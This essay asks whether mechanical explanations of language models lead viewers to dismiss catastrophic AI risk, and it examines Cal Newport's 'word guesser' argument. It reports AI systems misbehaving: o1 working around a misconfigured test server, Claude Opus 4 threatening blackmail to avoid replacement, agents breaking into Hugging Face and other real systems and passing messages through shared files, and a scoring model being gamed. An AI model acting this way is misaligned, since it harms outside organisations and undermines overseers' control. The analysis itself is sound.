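# Does explaining how language models work lead viewers to dismiss AI risk?

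## How a language model is explained, and what the dispute is about

A language model is a program that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next piece of text. ChatGPT, Claude and other chatbots run on language models. Many videos, lectures and free courses now explain to the general public how these models work, usually by going through their parts and the arithmetic that connects them. A mechanical explanation describes a model in those terms rather than by its goals or uses.

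People disagree about how a mechanical explanation of a language model affects a viewer's sense of danger. Some predict that it makes the danger look silly. The viewer sees text go in, tables of numbers get multiplied and a likely next word come out, and decides that nothing of the sort could threaten anybody. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *When it Comes to AI*, examines the mechanism and finds nothing in it that could want or plan. Others predict that the explanation unsettles viewers, because they also learn that no one picked the numbers and no one can fully say what they do. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has written, in a passage that IBM quotes, that outsiders are often "surprised and alarmed" to hear this. Either prediction about viewers could come true regardless of how large the danger really is.

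The danger at issue is catastrophic AI risk: the chance that AI causes disaster on a large scale, including by escaping human control. California put a version of the idea into law in September 2025. Under the act, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, the risk must be that a developer's most powerful models will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

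- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

False answers already do harm, and they are a different danger from loss of control. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, mentions two court cases. *Mata v. Avianca* exposed case citations that an AI had made up, and in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* a tribunal held the airline liable for its chatbot's misinformation. The two kinds of danger are easy to confuse. According to IISD's summary, *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, the 2026 International AI Safety Report classes both unreliability and possible loss of control as malfunctions. But a person can be very worried about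 invented citations without thinking about loss of control.

### From text to the next token

Grant Sanderson makes 3Blue1Brown, a YouTube channel about mathematics. In *Transformers, the tech behind LLMs*, Sanderson and Sun (2024) go through a language model's calculation in the same order as many other explainers.

The program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. In one example, "cleverest" becomes three tokens, "cle", "ve" and "rest". Each model has a fixed list of tokens. GPT-4's list has 100,277 entries, according to *Deep Dive into LLMs like ChatGPT* (Karpathy, 2025), a lecture of about three and a half hours by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. A token's number on the list has no meaning of its own, and Karpathy suggests picturing the numbers as different emojis.

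Next the program looks up a vector, which is a list of numbers, for each token. In GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, each vector has 12,288 numbers. Training tends to give words with similar meanings similar vectors, and some directions also come to carry meaning. In the usual example, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result near the vector for "queen". Sanderson tried this on a small model and found that the result was further from "queen" than textbooks suggest, and that examples using family relations worked better.

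The vectors then go through many layers of two alternating kinds. In an attention layer, each vector takes in information from the others, so the numbers for "model" come out differently after "fashion" than after "machine learning". A feed-forward layer applies the same calculation to each vector separately. Nearly all the computation in both is matrix multiplication. A matrix is a table of numbers. To multiply it by a vector, the program multiplies each entry in a row by the matching entry in the vector, adds up the products, and repeats this for every row. The program also applies simple non-linear functions between the multiplications, because without them all the layers together would amount to one linear formula.

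By the end, the last vector in the sequence has to contain all the information used to predict the next token. One more matrix, with a row for every token on the list, turns this vector into a score for each token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The program draws a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the whole calculation again on the longer text. Repeating these steps many times produces a chatbot's reply.

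### A worked example

In *Intro to Large Language Models*, an hour-long talk for a general audience, Karpathy (2023) supposes that a model given the words "cat sat on a" assigns "mat" a probability of 97 percent. A smaller example shows how a model computes the scores behind such a figure. Suppose a model knows only three words, "mat", "dog" and "sky", and its layers have reduced the preceding text to the vector (1, 2). The final matrix has the row (1, 1) for "mat", so "mat" scores 1 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 3. "Dog", with the row (0, 1), scores 2, and "sky", with the row (1, 0), scores 1. The University of Oxford's *Transformers* (2025), a set of lecture slides, gives this step as z = Wh, where h is the vector, W is the matrix and z is the scores.

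Softmax raises the number e, about 2.718, to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. Here the three powers are about 20.09, 7.39 and 2.72, which add up to 30.19, so "mat" gets a probability of 20.09 / 30.19, or about 0.67. "Sky" gets 0.09 and "dog" gets 0.24, so the program would write "dog" about one time in four. An operator who wants more predictable output can divide the scores by a number below 1, called the temperature, before applying softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "mat" rises to 0.87.

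The entries in the matrix are parameters, which are numbers inside the model that are set by training, not typed in by a programmer. Suppose the next word in the training text was "mat". A training step measures how badly the model did by taking the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to "mat", which comes to 0.41. It then moves every parameter slightly in the direction that makes this figure smaller. For each row of the final matrix, the training program multiplies the vector by the learning rate and by the target minus the word's probability, then adds the result to the row. The target is 1 for "mat" and 0 for the other words. With a learning rate of 0.1, the row for "mat" gains 0.1 × (1 − 0.67) × (1, 2), or about (0.033, 0.067).

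| Next word | Row before | Score | Probability | Row after one step | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mat | (1, 1) | 3 | 0.67 | (1.033, 1.067) | 0.72 |
| dog | (0, 1) | 2 | 0.24 | (−0.024, 0.951) | 0.20 |
| sky | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.09 | (0.991, −0.018) | 0.08 |

People chose the training text, the update rule and the learning rate, but no one chose the resulting value of 1.033. In a real model, the same step also changes the numbers in all the earlier layers, which produced the vector (1, 2).

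This toy has six parameters in its final matrix. GPT-3's final matrix has 50,257 rows of 12,288 numbers, more than 617 million parameters, and the whole model has 175 billion parameters in just under 28,000 matrices. Karpathy's blog post *microgpt* (February 2026) gives a complete working model between these sizes in 200 lines of code. It has 4,192 parameters and trains for about a minute on some 32,000 first names, one letter at a time. At the start, it gives the correct next symbol a probability of about 4 percent, no better than guessing among 27 symbols. After a thousand steps, the typical probability is about 9 percent, which is enough for the program to produce names such as "kamon" and "vialan".

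### What short explanations pass over

The example above covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token of existing text. A model that has only been pretrained is a poor chatbot. In the *Deep Dive* lecture, Karpathy calls a model at this stage a very expensive autocomplete. When he asks one what 2 + 2 is, it continues the text instead of answering, and may drift into philosophy.

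Developers then adjust the model in several later stages, together called post-training, towards answers that people, other models or automatic checks score highly. Karpathy compares the whole of training to a school textbook. Pretraining corresponds to the exposition. In the next stage, which corresponds to the worked examples, people write good conversations and developers train the model on them with the same next-token rule. In the last stage, which corresponds to the practice problems, the model generates many attempts at a problem, a program checks which ones reached the correct answer, and further training makes those attempts more likely.

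The arithmetic hardly changes between these stages, but the target does. In pretraining, the probability of "mat" rose because somebody once wrote "mat" in that place, whereas in the practice stage it would rise because an answer containing the word scored well. "It was trained to predict the next word" therefore describes the start of training better than the end, even though the finished model still produces one token at a time. Lin adds that post-training changes the same parameters that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so it is not a filter on top of an unchanged core. The International AI Safety Report, in the extract reproduced in barnoldlaw's *AI Safety* (2026), attributes a growing share of recent gains in ability to techniques that developers apply after the initial training.

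Training a model on scores can also fail in a way that training it to copy text cannot. Jokes have no correct answer to check against, so developers train a second network to imitate human ratings and use it to score the model's jokes. Karpathy says that if this training goes on too long, the top-rated joke about pelicans becomes a string of "the the the", because the scoring network happens to give that nonsense a perfect score. He treats this as an engineering limit and a reason to stop after a few hundred updates. People who fear loss of control tend to see such cases as examples of a more general problem, in which a system scores well by means that no one intended.

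Explanations also commonly omit agents. An agent is a language model run in a loop by a program that carries out the actions the model chooses, such as searching, running code or sending a message. To search, for example, the model writes a query between special markers. The program stops the text there, runs the search, pastes in the results and lets the model continue. Each call to the model is still next-token prediction, but the loop can do things that the model alone cannot. Lin's example is GeneGPT, in which an OpenAI model had access to genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on a test of genomics questions, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44.

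How much of this a viewer hears depends a good deal on the explainer's length. Sanderson's seven-minute video *Large Language Models explained briefly* spends more than two minutes on pretraining and about half a minute on post-training, although Sanderson calls the latter "just as important". It does not mention agents. The *Deep Dive* spends more than half of the lecture on post-training. It presents agents only as something to expect soon, and describes models as not yet able to string tasks together over long periods. That description was fair in February 2025 but is now out of date.

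### Where the explainers leave the viewer

The rival predictions are in dispute largely because most of the best-known explainers contain both deflating and alarming material, so the same explainer can support either prediction.

*Large Language Models explained briefly* (Sanderson and Sun, 2024), the written version of Sanderson's short video, begins with a machine that finishes a torn film script by predicting one word after another. It ends with the point that a model's specific behavior is "an emergent phenomenon" of how training tunes the parameters, meaning that the behavior arises from the parameters together and no designer put it in. This makes it very hard to work out why the model makes the predictions it does. In the video, Sanderson makes the same point in about twenty seconds, then adds one sentence calling the resulting text "uncannily fluent, fascinating, and even useful".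 Viewers therefore hear that the behavior is hard to explain, but the mood of the ending is wonder, and Sanderson draws no conclusion about whether the models are dangerous.

Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West separate the two ideas by several lessons in their online course. In the first lesson, *Autocomplete in Overdrive*, they state that language models are fundamentally autocomplete systems, like the one on a phone but vastly more powerful. They also describe post-training as teaching the machine what people want to hear, and they blame it for flattery. They close by warning readers not to credit these systems with understanding human experience or with logical reasoning. The warning about reasoning is now outdated. The lesson's sample conversations date from January 2025, and a year later the International AI Safety Report recorded gold-medal performance on International Mathematical Olympiad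 questions.

Four lessons later, in *Hard to understand, harder to fix*, Bergstrom and West explain that about a trillion learned parameters interact in ways no human planned, that nobody can debug the result like an ordinary program, and that developers are left patching one fault after another. This states the premise of the second prediction very well, but Bergstrom and West's worry is that models make things up and that it may be impossible to stop them. Someone who accepts the whole course will probably trust chatbots less, but it is much less clear what that person will think about catastrophe. A reader who stops after the first lesson will have seen only the autocomplete explanation.

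Karpathy's introductions differ from one another. In the 2023 talk, right after explaining the mechanism, he says that researchers know exactly which mathematical operations happen at every stage but not how the billions of parameters work together to produce a prediction. He says that we understand the parts of a car, whereas these models are "mostly inscrutable artifacts" that have to be studied by measuring what they do. One of his examples is that GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother but, when asked about her by name, could not say who her son was. He also mentions interpretability, the research that tries to find out what a trained model's internal calculations represent and do. The talk then covers post-training and tools and ends with security, mainly the ways people can trick or tamper with a model. Loss of control is not among its main topics.

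Karpathy ends the 2025 *Deep Dive* by advising viewers to use models as tools and check their work. He says the models are brilliant in most places but have holes in others, like Swiss cheese, and gives the example of a model that solves Olympiad problems and then says that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. In *microgpt*, he answers the question of whether the model understands anything by saying that, mechanically, "no magic is happening" and that the 200 lines of code contain the whole mechanism. He does not repeat his earlier remark about inscrutable parameters there.

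The talk and the blog post need not contradict each other. The 200 lines contain the whole procedure for training and running a model, but a reader can understand that procedure perfectly without knowing what a large model has learned through it. The 2023 talk covers the procedure and then immediately says that the parameters are inscrutable, while someone who has read only the blog post has learned about the procedure alone. The effect of a mechanical explanation probably depends less on whether it is mechanical than on how much it explains and which danger, if any, the presenter connects with the gaps in understanding. This is a guess based on the content, not on evidence of what viewers take away.

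### Five things an explanation might change

"Taking AI less seriously" can mean several different changes of mind, and a researcher would need a different question to detect each one.

| What might change | A question that would measure it |
|---|---|
| Beliefs about ability | Could a language model find and exploit a flaw in a bank's software? |
| Mental capacity attribution | Can it reason, intend, remember or feel? |
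| Trust in answers | Would you rely on what it tells you about a medicine? |
| Perceived catastrophic risk | How likely is AI to cause a disaster on a large scale? |
| Support for regulation | Should the law require safety tests before a company releases a model? |

An explanation can change some of these and leave the rest alone, or move two of them in opposite directions. The distinction people most easily lose is between ability and mental capacity. Lin separates competence at tasks from agency, which means having beliefs, desires and intentions, and holds that current models have a good deal of competence without anything like a human mind behind it. If Lin is right, a viewer could correctly conclude that a model wants nothing and still have no reason to think it less able to write an attack on a computer network. Similarly, expert help with a biological weapon, one of the risks in California's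 definition, requires no intention from the model, since the person asking supplies it. Evading control is the risk on that list for which it seems natural to ask whether a model can have aims, and even there people disagree about how much of a mind is necessary.

Trust and perceived risk can also change independently. Bergstrom and West's students have good reason to trust a chatbot's answers less. They might take its unreliability as a sign that it is too weak to be dangerous, or they might be alarmed that companies are connecting something so unreliable to real systems. Support for regulation is even less closely tied to perceived risk, because people want rules for AI out of concern about jobs, privacy or fraud, and a viewer who has stopped worrying about catastrophe may still support them for those reasons.

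The worry is that explainer videos lower viewers' perception of catastrophic AI risk by leading them to dismiss it, which here means concluding that it deserves little attention because of what a model is made of or trained to do. A viewer who comes to think disaster less likely after weighing companies' safety measures has not dismissed the risk. Perceived risk is how dangerous a person believes something to be, and a fall in it does not by itself show that the viewer has made a mistake, since the person may have started out too frightened. An experiment that finds viewers trust a chatbot less, or credit it with less of a mind, does not by itself show whether they dismiss catastrophic risk.

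## The argument from word prediction to low risk

Most of the well-known explainers leave viewers to work out what the mechanics imply about danger. Cal Newport, a Georgetown University professor with a doctorate in computer science from MIT, draws a conclusion for them in *The Case Against Superintelligence* (2025), a podcast episode that he also released as a video. He spends more than twenty minutes explaining how language models and agents work, and then tells the audience why this should make them less afraid.

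The episode is a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about rogue AI since the early 2000s and co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On Ezra Klein's podcast, Yudkowsky had argued that developers already fail to control their models and that the same failure will kill everyone once the models are far more intelligent than people. In his view, the machines would not need to hate us to kill us, just as people who build a skyscraper kill the ants on the site without meaning to.

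One of Yudkowsky's examples was a security exercise in which o1, an OpenAI model, had to retrieve a file from a protected server. The people running the exercise had misconfigured the system, and the server was off. The model found another way in, started the server itself and used the startup command to output the file. No one had programmed it to do that. Newport spends much of the episode explaining why he doesn't find this frightening.

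### Scholars, a word guesser and a control program

Newport describes each layer of a language model as a long table of scholars. A roll of paper with the words "Cal is a" in the middle passes from table to table. The first scholars note around the words that the text is about Cal and that it is a description. Later scholars look up rules that match these notes and send the roll on to colleagues with the relevant specialty, until the last table produces a single word, which in his example is "dork". In this analogy, training starts with people off the street, who guess badly, and corrects them a little at a time, hundreds of billions of times or more.

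Newport acknowledges that complicated logic, rules and information can emerge in a model through training on word prediction. For example, a model gets better at predicting what follows "two plus three equals" if it has learned to add, so training can build something like a circuit for arithmetic inside it.

He calls post-training "tuning" and compares it to using a whip and some candy on the trained scholars. Developers show the model a few hundred thousand examples, such as questions about bombs, and push it towards some answers and away from others. This works fairly well, but someone who phrases a question cleverly enough may reach parts of the model that the tuning didn't affect.

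The last part is the control program, Newport's own term for the code that turns a model into an agent. A person writes this code in an ordinary programming language, and Newport says there is "nothing mysterious about it". The model stays the same from one call to the next.

Newport separates an agent into a model that guesses the next word and a control program that keeps calling it, and he concludes, "There are no intentions. There are no plans." No one knows how the model arrives at its guesses, and the opposite argument about what viewers learn starts from this fact. It also means that an agent will sometimes do things its makers did not expect, so Newport calls agents "unpredictable", but he objects to "hard to control". He compares them to a golden retriever with a weed whacker strapped to its back, which may wreck the television without intending to.

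Newport explains o1's behavior in the same way. Many online articles describe what to do when a server in such an exercise is down, so the model was probably continuing a familiar kind of document. He applies the same reasoning to a well-known test of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, in which the testers gave the model a role at a fictional company and emails revealing that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. The model often threatened to expose the affair. Newport sees this as a word guesser finishing an obvious story, especially since the testers had left it only two options, blackmail or accepting its replacement.

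### The argument in steps

Laid out in full, the route from the mechanics to low risk looks like this:

1. A language model is trained to guess the next word, and guessing the next word is all it does.
2. Something that only guesses words has no intentions or plans.
3. The program that turns a model into an agent is ordinary code, and it adds no intentions either.
4. An agent may therefore do unexpected things, but it is not pursuing anything of its own.
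5. AI can escape human control and cause a catastrophe only if it is pursuing something of its own.
6. Catastrophe from loss of control is therefore unlikely.

Newport argues for steps 1 through 4. He never states step 5 and doesn't strictly need to, because he argues separately that nobody is about to build a machine powerful enough to do what Yudkowsky fears. But he tells his audience that many of the scary scenarios "become much less scary" once they think in terms of control programs and word guessers. A viewer who remembers only this part of the episode will need something like step 5 to conclude that the risk is low.

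### What the argument gets right

The argument from word prediction is most convincing as a rule about evidence. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so their output will sound like a person with motives whether or not they have any. In *Talking About Large Language Models*, the AI researcher Murray Shanahan recommends that we keep reminding ourselves what the model was trained to do. When we ask a bare model who first walked on the Moon, we are really asking which words are likely to follow that question in the kind of text it learned from. Shanahan limits this point to the bare model. He thinks talk of beliefs becomes easier to justify when the model is part of a larger system that can check its words against the world.

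Newport applies a similar rule to an incident from July 2026, when an OpenAI system taking a cybersecurity test broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which stored the answers. OpenAI later published excerpts from the agents' written reasoning, including "This is wild, multi-agent coordination, clearly infrastructure hacking. We should not." Many readers took this as evidence of a plot. In *Are We at War with AI Agent "Civilizations"?*, Newport gives two reasons to doubt that. Studies have found that the reasoning a model writes down can have little to do with how it reached its answer. Models' training data also includes a lot of science fiction about AI running amok, and models are more likely to write in that style when the prompt mentions that they are AI.

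Both are good reasons not to treat such a sentence as a confession, and equally good reasons not to be reassured when the written reasoning looks innocent. Neither explains the break-in itself.

Some critics instead conclude from how language models work that people should focus on present harms. The linguist Emily Bender co-wrote the 2021 paper that called language models "stochastic parrots", meaning that they stitch together likely sequences of words without reference to meaning. Bender has argued that talk of powerful digital minds distracts from what companies are doing now, such as exploiting workers and flooding the internet with synthetic text. Newport also sees such talk as a distraction and would rather discuss deepfakes. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a related position that doesn't depend on word prediction. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight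 First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, and criticize both utopians and pessimists for treating it like a separate species.

None of this depends on AI being weak, and present harms would deserve attention even if future harms were just as real. Whether present harms should take priority depends on how likely a catastrophe is, and knowing that language models predict words is not enough to determine that.

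### Is guessing the next word all a model does?

In *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, a 2026 column for The Argument, the journalist Kelsey Piper calls the claim "highbrow misinformation". She borrows the term from Joseph Heath, who used it for statements about climate change that are rarely technically false but leave well-informed readers with the wrong idea.

Piper's demonstration uses GPT-2, a small, old model. Because it has had only pretraining, it continues a question instead of answering it, like the model Karpathy asked for 2 + 2. When asked to say in iambic pentameter who was president in 1880, it rambles about a Mrs. Taylor and some old documents. A current chatbot answers the question in verse, though not very well. Piper also points out that a chatbot can write deliberately improbable sentences on request, which it should be unable to do if it could only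 pick the most likely word.

GPT-2 is so weak that the comparison makes post-training look more powerful than it is. A large model that had only been pretrained would do much better. Piper also credits post-training with almost all of the intelligent behavior we see, which seems too strong because so much of a model's knowledge comes from pretraining. One of her readers replied that every model is still a next-token predictor at every stage, and that post-training merely shifts the predictions.

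The reader is right about the form of the output, but the word "trained" in step 1 is misleading. Newport says the underlying model has "only one goal", which is to treat its input as part of a real document and guess how the document continues. That describes pretraining but not the later practice stage, which rewards correct answers whether or not they resemble anything a person wrote. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, has made the same objection to "just predicting the next word". Newport's account of tuning describes sample questions and good or bad responses but leaves out this kind of practice.

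In a later essay, *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, Newport accepts that post-training shapes a chatbot's tone and blocks answers to obviously dangerous questions, but thinks it is "much too crude" to give a model a sense of human norms. If he is right, as he may well be, post-training has made the models far better at finishing tasks without making them reliably respect the limits that people take for granted, and it's hard to see why that combination would be reassuring.

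### Can something trained to guess words plan?

Step 2 moves from what a model was trained on to what can be going on inside it. In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander says this confuses two levels. Evolution selected humans for survival and reproduction, but a person doing a math problem with the brain evolution produced can be thinking just about the math, not about sex or how a good grade will lead to a good job and then to children.

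Alexander also makes a closer comparison, with the human brain. According to the theory of predictive coding, the brain learns largely by predicting its next sensory input and correcting its errors. Knowing that tigers pounce, for example, helps it predict what a tiger will do. On this theory, human knowledge is partly a by-product of prediction, yet nobody concludes that people merely predict sensations. The theory isn't settled, and Alexander admits that he is simplifying. But his objection to the inference doesn't depend on it, because the example from evolution is enough to show that the target of a training process is a poor guide to what the resulting system does internally.

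Alexander also describes direct evidence from inside a model, a study in which Anthropic researchers looked at how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. Claude has to track the number of characters on the current line and compare it with the usual line length. It represents the count as a position along a twisted curve in a six-dimensional space, and makes the comparison by something like rotating one curve against another. A line break is a token, so this is next-token prediction, but the method is very different from looking up which word usually follows another.

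In another 2025 result, which bears more directly on planning, Anthropic researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, ending in "grab it". Before the model wrote any of the second line, internal activity representing "rabbit" and "habit" was already present, and it then wrote a line ending in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they inserted "green" instead, it wrote a line that led up to "green". So the model had selected an end word in advance, and that word affected the ones before it. The researchers also said their tracing method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so we can't infer from this result how often models plan.

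The statement "there are no plans" is false if it means that a model never settles on something several words ahead and works towards it. Newport may mean something more demanding, such as a goal that persists from one conversation to the next. Choosing a rhyme in advance is not evidence of such a goal, but his own explanation makes it hard to rule one out from the training objective. If learning to predict what follows "two plus three equals" can produce a circuit for arithmetic, then learning to predict what a scheming character does next could in principle produce a circuit for scheming. Finding out whether a particular model has such a circuit requires examining that model.

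The same goes for Newport's explanation of o1. He based it on a discussion in the OpenAI section of Reddit, and he says only that it was probably what happened. Suppose he is right that the model had learned the workaround from articles online. A human engineer would have learned it from the same articles, so we can't tell from where the model learned the method whether it was using it to achieve a goal.

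### What the control program adds

Step 3 is largely true. The loop that runs an agent can be a short piece of code that a programmer can read in full. It is less clear how much reading it helps the programmer predict what the agent will do.

In the podcast episode, Newport says that the chatbot has no memory of the user and that each answer starts afresh, "with no state in between". His essays from the summer of 2026 give a fuller account of how agents work. The program, which he now calls a harness, puts the task and a history of everything relevant so far into each new prompt. In long runs it stores and summarizes the results. A model that reasons in writing before it answers also uses its own text to hold intermediate results. The parameters don't change during any of this, but the model, the program and the stored text together carry information forward and can work on one task for days.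 Whether or not we call this memory, it lets an agent try something, see it fail and try something else.

The Hugging Face incident also shows that someone can understand the general design of these systems and still misdescribe a particular one. Newport first explained OpenAI's "agent swarms" as a way to limit prompt length, in which one loop hands a step to a second loop, as most coding tools do. On 1 September he added a correction. Details from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, implied that OpenAI had been running many hundreds of independent loops, and that some had begun leaving one another messages in shared files and directory names. Newport calls the messages the most unexpected part of the affair, though he also notes other commentators' point that OpenAI had reportedly tuned the model for cooperation.

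### Unpredictable or hard to control?

Much of the argument's comfort comes from describing AI as merely unpredictable. Something merely unpredictable, like the dog with the weed whacker, errs in all directions, and most of its errors don't help it, so a fence will usually hold it. An agent that keeps looking for ways to finish its task is harder to contain, even if it has no feelings, because it may look for a way past the fence.

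Newport's description of the loop fits the second kind fairly well. In his account of the o1 exercise, the program sends the model the situation and the goal, prompts it for the next step, carries out that step, sends back the result and prompts it again. The agent is therefore pursuing a goal, and step 5 should have been only about whether it does. Newport can still fairly say that the agent has no goal of its own, because the goal comes from people. One of his readers remarked that this is essentially the old thought experiment about a machine that is told to make paperclips and harms everyone by doing so.

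Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) provides some evidence about which kind of system we are dealing with. It covers four cases in which Claude models got into outside organizations' real systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases.

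Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) had named two alignment problems a little earlier: "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Neither is a wish for freedom, but both involve more than random error because the behavior leans towards getting the task done.

These cases could mislead us if they were just the most dramatic moments from an enormous number of runs. Agents also get confused, give up and type commands that do nothing, but news stories don't cover those runs. Anthropic's searches suggest that serious cases were rare in its own records. It first scanned about 141,000 transcripts, then widened the search to about 481 million and found no further incident as bad as the four.

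The rate was much higher in another setting. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, this time with internet access deliberately switched on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the intended scope in nine of the 43 runs, and these affected real people and organizations. That is about one run in five, too many for a freak accident. But the model had a hacking task and ran without its usual safeguards, so the rate is weak evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use.

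Newport doesn't dispute that such systems are dangerous. He explains that a model produces plausible text, which isn't always acceptable. A junior engineer asked to break into a test server understands that stealing the answers would defeat the purpose of the exercise, but a language model may produce the theft as a plausible next step. He calls the experiments negligent and says that regulators should put strong constraints on these loops and hold companies strictly liable for the damage. He also points to powerful systems that show no such behavior, including Tesla's self-driving software and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Those are good counterexamples to the idea that any sufficiently capable AI will rebel, but they don't reduce the danger from language model agents, which companies are building and selling in large numbers.

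Newport and Anthropic agree on the facts more than their vocabularies suggest. Both say that the models did harmful things while doing a task that people had given them. They disagree about the remedy, since Newport wants companies to stop running such loops with dangerous tools and Anthropic is trying to correct the models. Newport's language has also been somewhat inconsistent. In the notes to a later podcast episode, *Are We About to Lose Control of AI?*, he titles one chapter "These tools are completely controllable". This is compatible with the essays if he means that people can always decline to build the loop or can switch it off. But control would then depend on people and companies being careful, and viewers can't judge whether they will be from an explanation of the matrices inside a model.

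Step 5 therefore fails. A cyberattack that a model carries out without human oversight meets California's definition of catastrophic risk if it does enough damage, regardless of intent. Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk". The two differ partly in scale, and he has to rely on his other argument, about how capable these systems can become, to say how large the damage could get.

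### The separate case against superintelligence

In the second half of the episode, Newport complains that Yudkowsky never explains how anyone would build a superintelligent machine. The closest thing to an explanation he finds is recursive self-improvement, in which people build an AI slightly more intelligent than themselves, it builds a better one, and so on. He regards this as a rhetorical trick that lets someone predict superintelligence without describing a working design, and he gives three reasons for thinking that such self-improvement won't happen.

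His first reason is based on word prediction. A language model could write the code for an AI beyond human ability only if its training text contained many examples of such code, and none exist because people aren't clever enough to have written them. His second reason is that AI coding tools were leveling off at a disappointing standard. He cited an October 2025 post in which the investor Chamath Palihapitiya, normally an AI enthusiast, called "vibe coding" (having AI write whole programs from a description) a joke, next to a chart of falling traffic. His third reason is that making the models bigger had stopped producing large gains, so companies had resorted to tuning them for narrow tasks and benchmarks.

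Newport then describes what he calls the philosopher's fallacy. A bioethicist, for example, might spend twenty years working out how high a fence would have to be to hold a cloned velociraptor, and gradually forget that nobody can clone one. He says Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom started from a legitimate "what if" and thought about the consequences for so long that they came to treat the "if" as settled. In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, the essay that accompanied the episode, he dates this change to the release of ChatGPT.

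The warning is fair and applies to anyone who has spent years on a hypothetical. A weakness of the comparison is that no one is trying to clone dinosaurs, as Newport himself says, while several of the richest companies in the world are trying to build superintelligence. A reader who works on AI safety but doubts that language models will lead to superintelligence replied that if thousands of experts were spending billions on cloning a tyrannosaur, people should certainly be giving talks about fences.

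Events in the year after the episode weakened the first two reasons. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its models had solved the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours (Mukunda, 2026, *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*). The problem concerns the equations of fluid flow, and mathematicians had been stuck on it since the 1930s. About 10,000 agents worked on the solution, and a computer checked the proof. In November, the mathematician Terence Tao wrote about further proofs on the same equations and on the related Euler equations. Mathematicians had produced these proofs with heavy use of AI, and the proofs also come in versions that a computer can check. Baker (2026), in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, describes students and untenured researchers "freaking out" at how quickly the new tools are changing the field.

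The training text did not contain a solution to Navier–Stokes. The principle that a model can produce only the kind of thing it has already read is wrong. Newport's most direct argument from word prediction to a limit on ability relies on that principle, so it fails.

However, a proof is a favorable case because a computer can check whether each step is valid, so a system can make a vast number of attempts and keep what works. There is no comparable way to check whether a new AI design will be more intelligent. Somebody has to build it and train it, which takes time and a great deal of money. By November 2026 Newport was emphasizing limits of this sort. A Taiwanese news report, 林 (2026), *紐波特質疑超級智慧路徑，焦點在AI能否自行研究*, summarizes a commentary in which he lists data for training and checking, major scientific breakthroughs and computing power as possible obstacles to self-improvement. These objections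 are better than the one about word guessing, and they depend very little on how a language model works inside.

The evidence on AI research is mixed. METR estimated that Anthropic's models made about two years of progress in one year, measured by the earlier pace. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reports the estimate with some suspicion. METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to help from AI, with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic, which was about to sell shares to the public, redacted the evidence that METR had found most useful. Even so, a doubling of the pace would be surprising if the tools had leveled off in 2025.

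CRUX, a project that evaluates AI on open-ended tasks, provides some evidence for the other side. It gave agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to judge the results. According to 林, each agent in the October 2026 round had seven days and $10,000 of model access, plus computing resources for experiments. The agents designed better experiments than in the first round, but the authors still rejected both pieces of work. The agents had trouble giving up on unpromising directions and responding to criticism. The test was very small, and the judges knew the work came from AI.

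The two camps may not mean the same thing by superintelligence. At a Georgetown event in November, Newport suggested that a future intelligent system might consist of several AIs, each with its own specialty. Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thought that very large numbers of agents working together might already count as a kind of superintelligence. If Toner's usage is reasonable, the question of whether a single word guesser can become a superior mind may be about the wrong kind of system.

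### What remains after "just autocomplete"

The argument from word prediction to low risk does not work as it stands. Models are trained on more than word prediction, they can work towards something they have not yet written, and a system can do serious damage pursuing a goal that someone else gave it. These points do not show that an AI takeover is likely, because a takeover would also require systems that can outmaneuver the people and institutions trying to stop them, aims that conflict with ours and survive attempts at correction, and enough access to the world to act on those aims. Planning a rhyme a line ahead is not evidence for any of these, and a break-in during a badly configured test is evidence for only a small part of them.

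Piper rejects the view that language models are stochastic parrots, but says there are still reasons to think AI will never develop a will that could conflict with humanity's, and reasons to call your congressman. Alexander's essay argues that models think in something like the sense that people do, but does not address whether they are dangerous.

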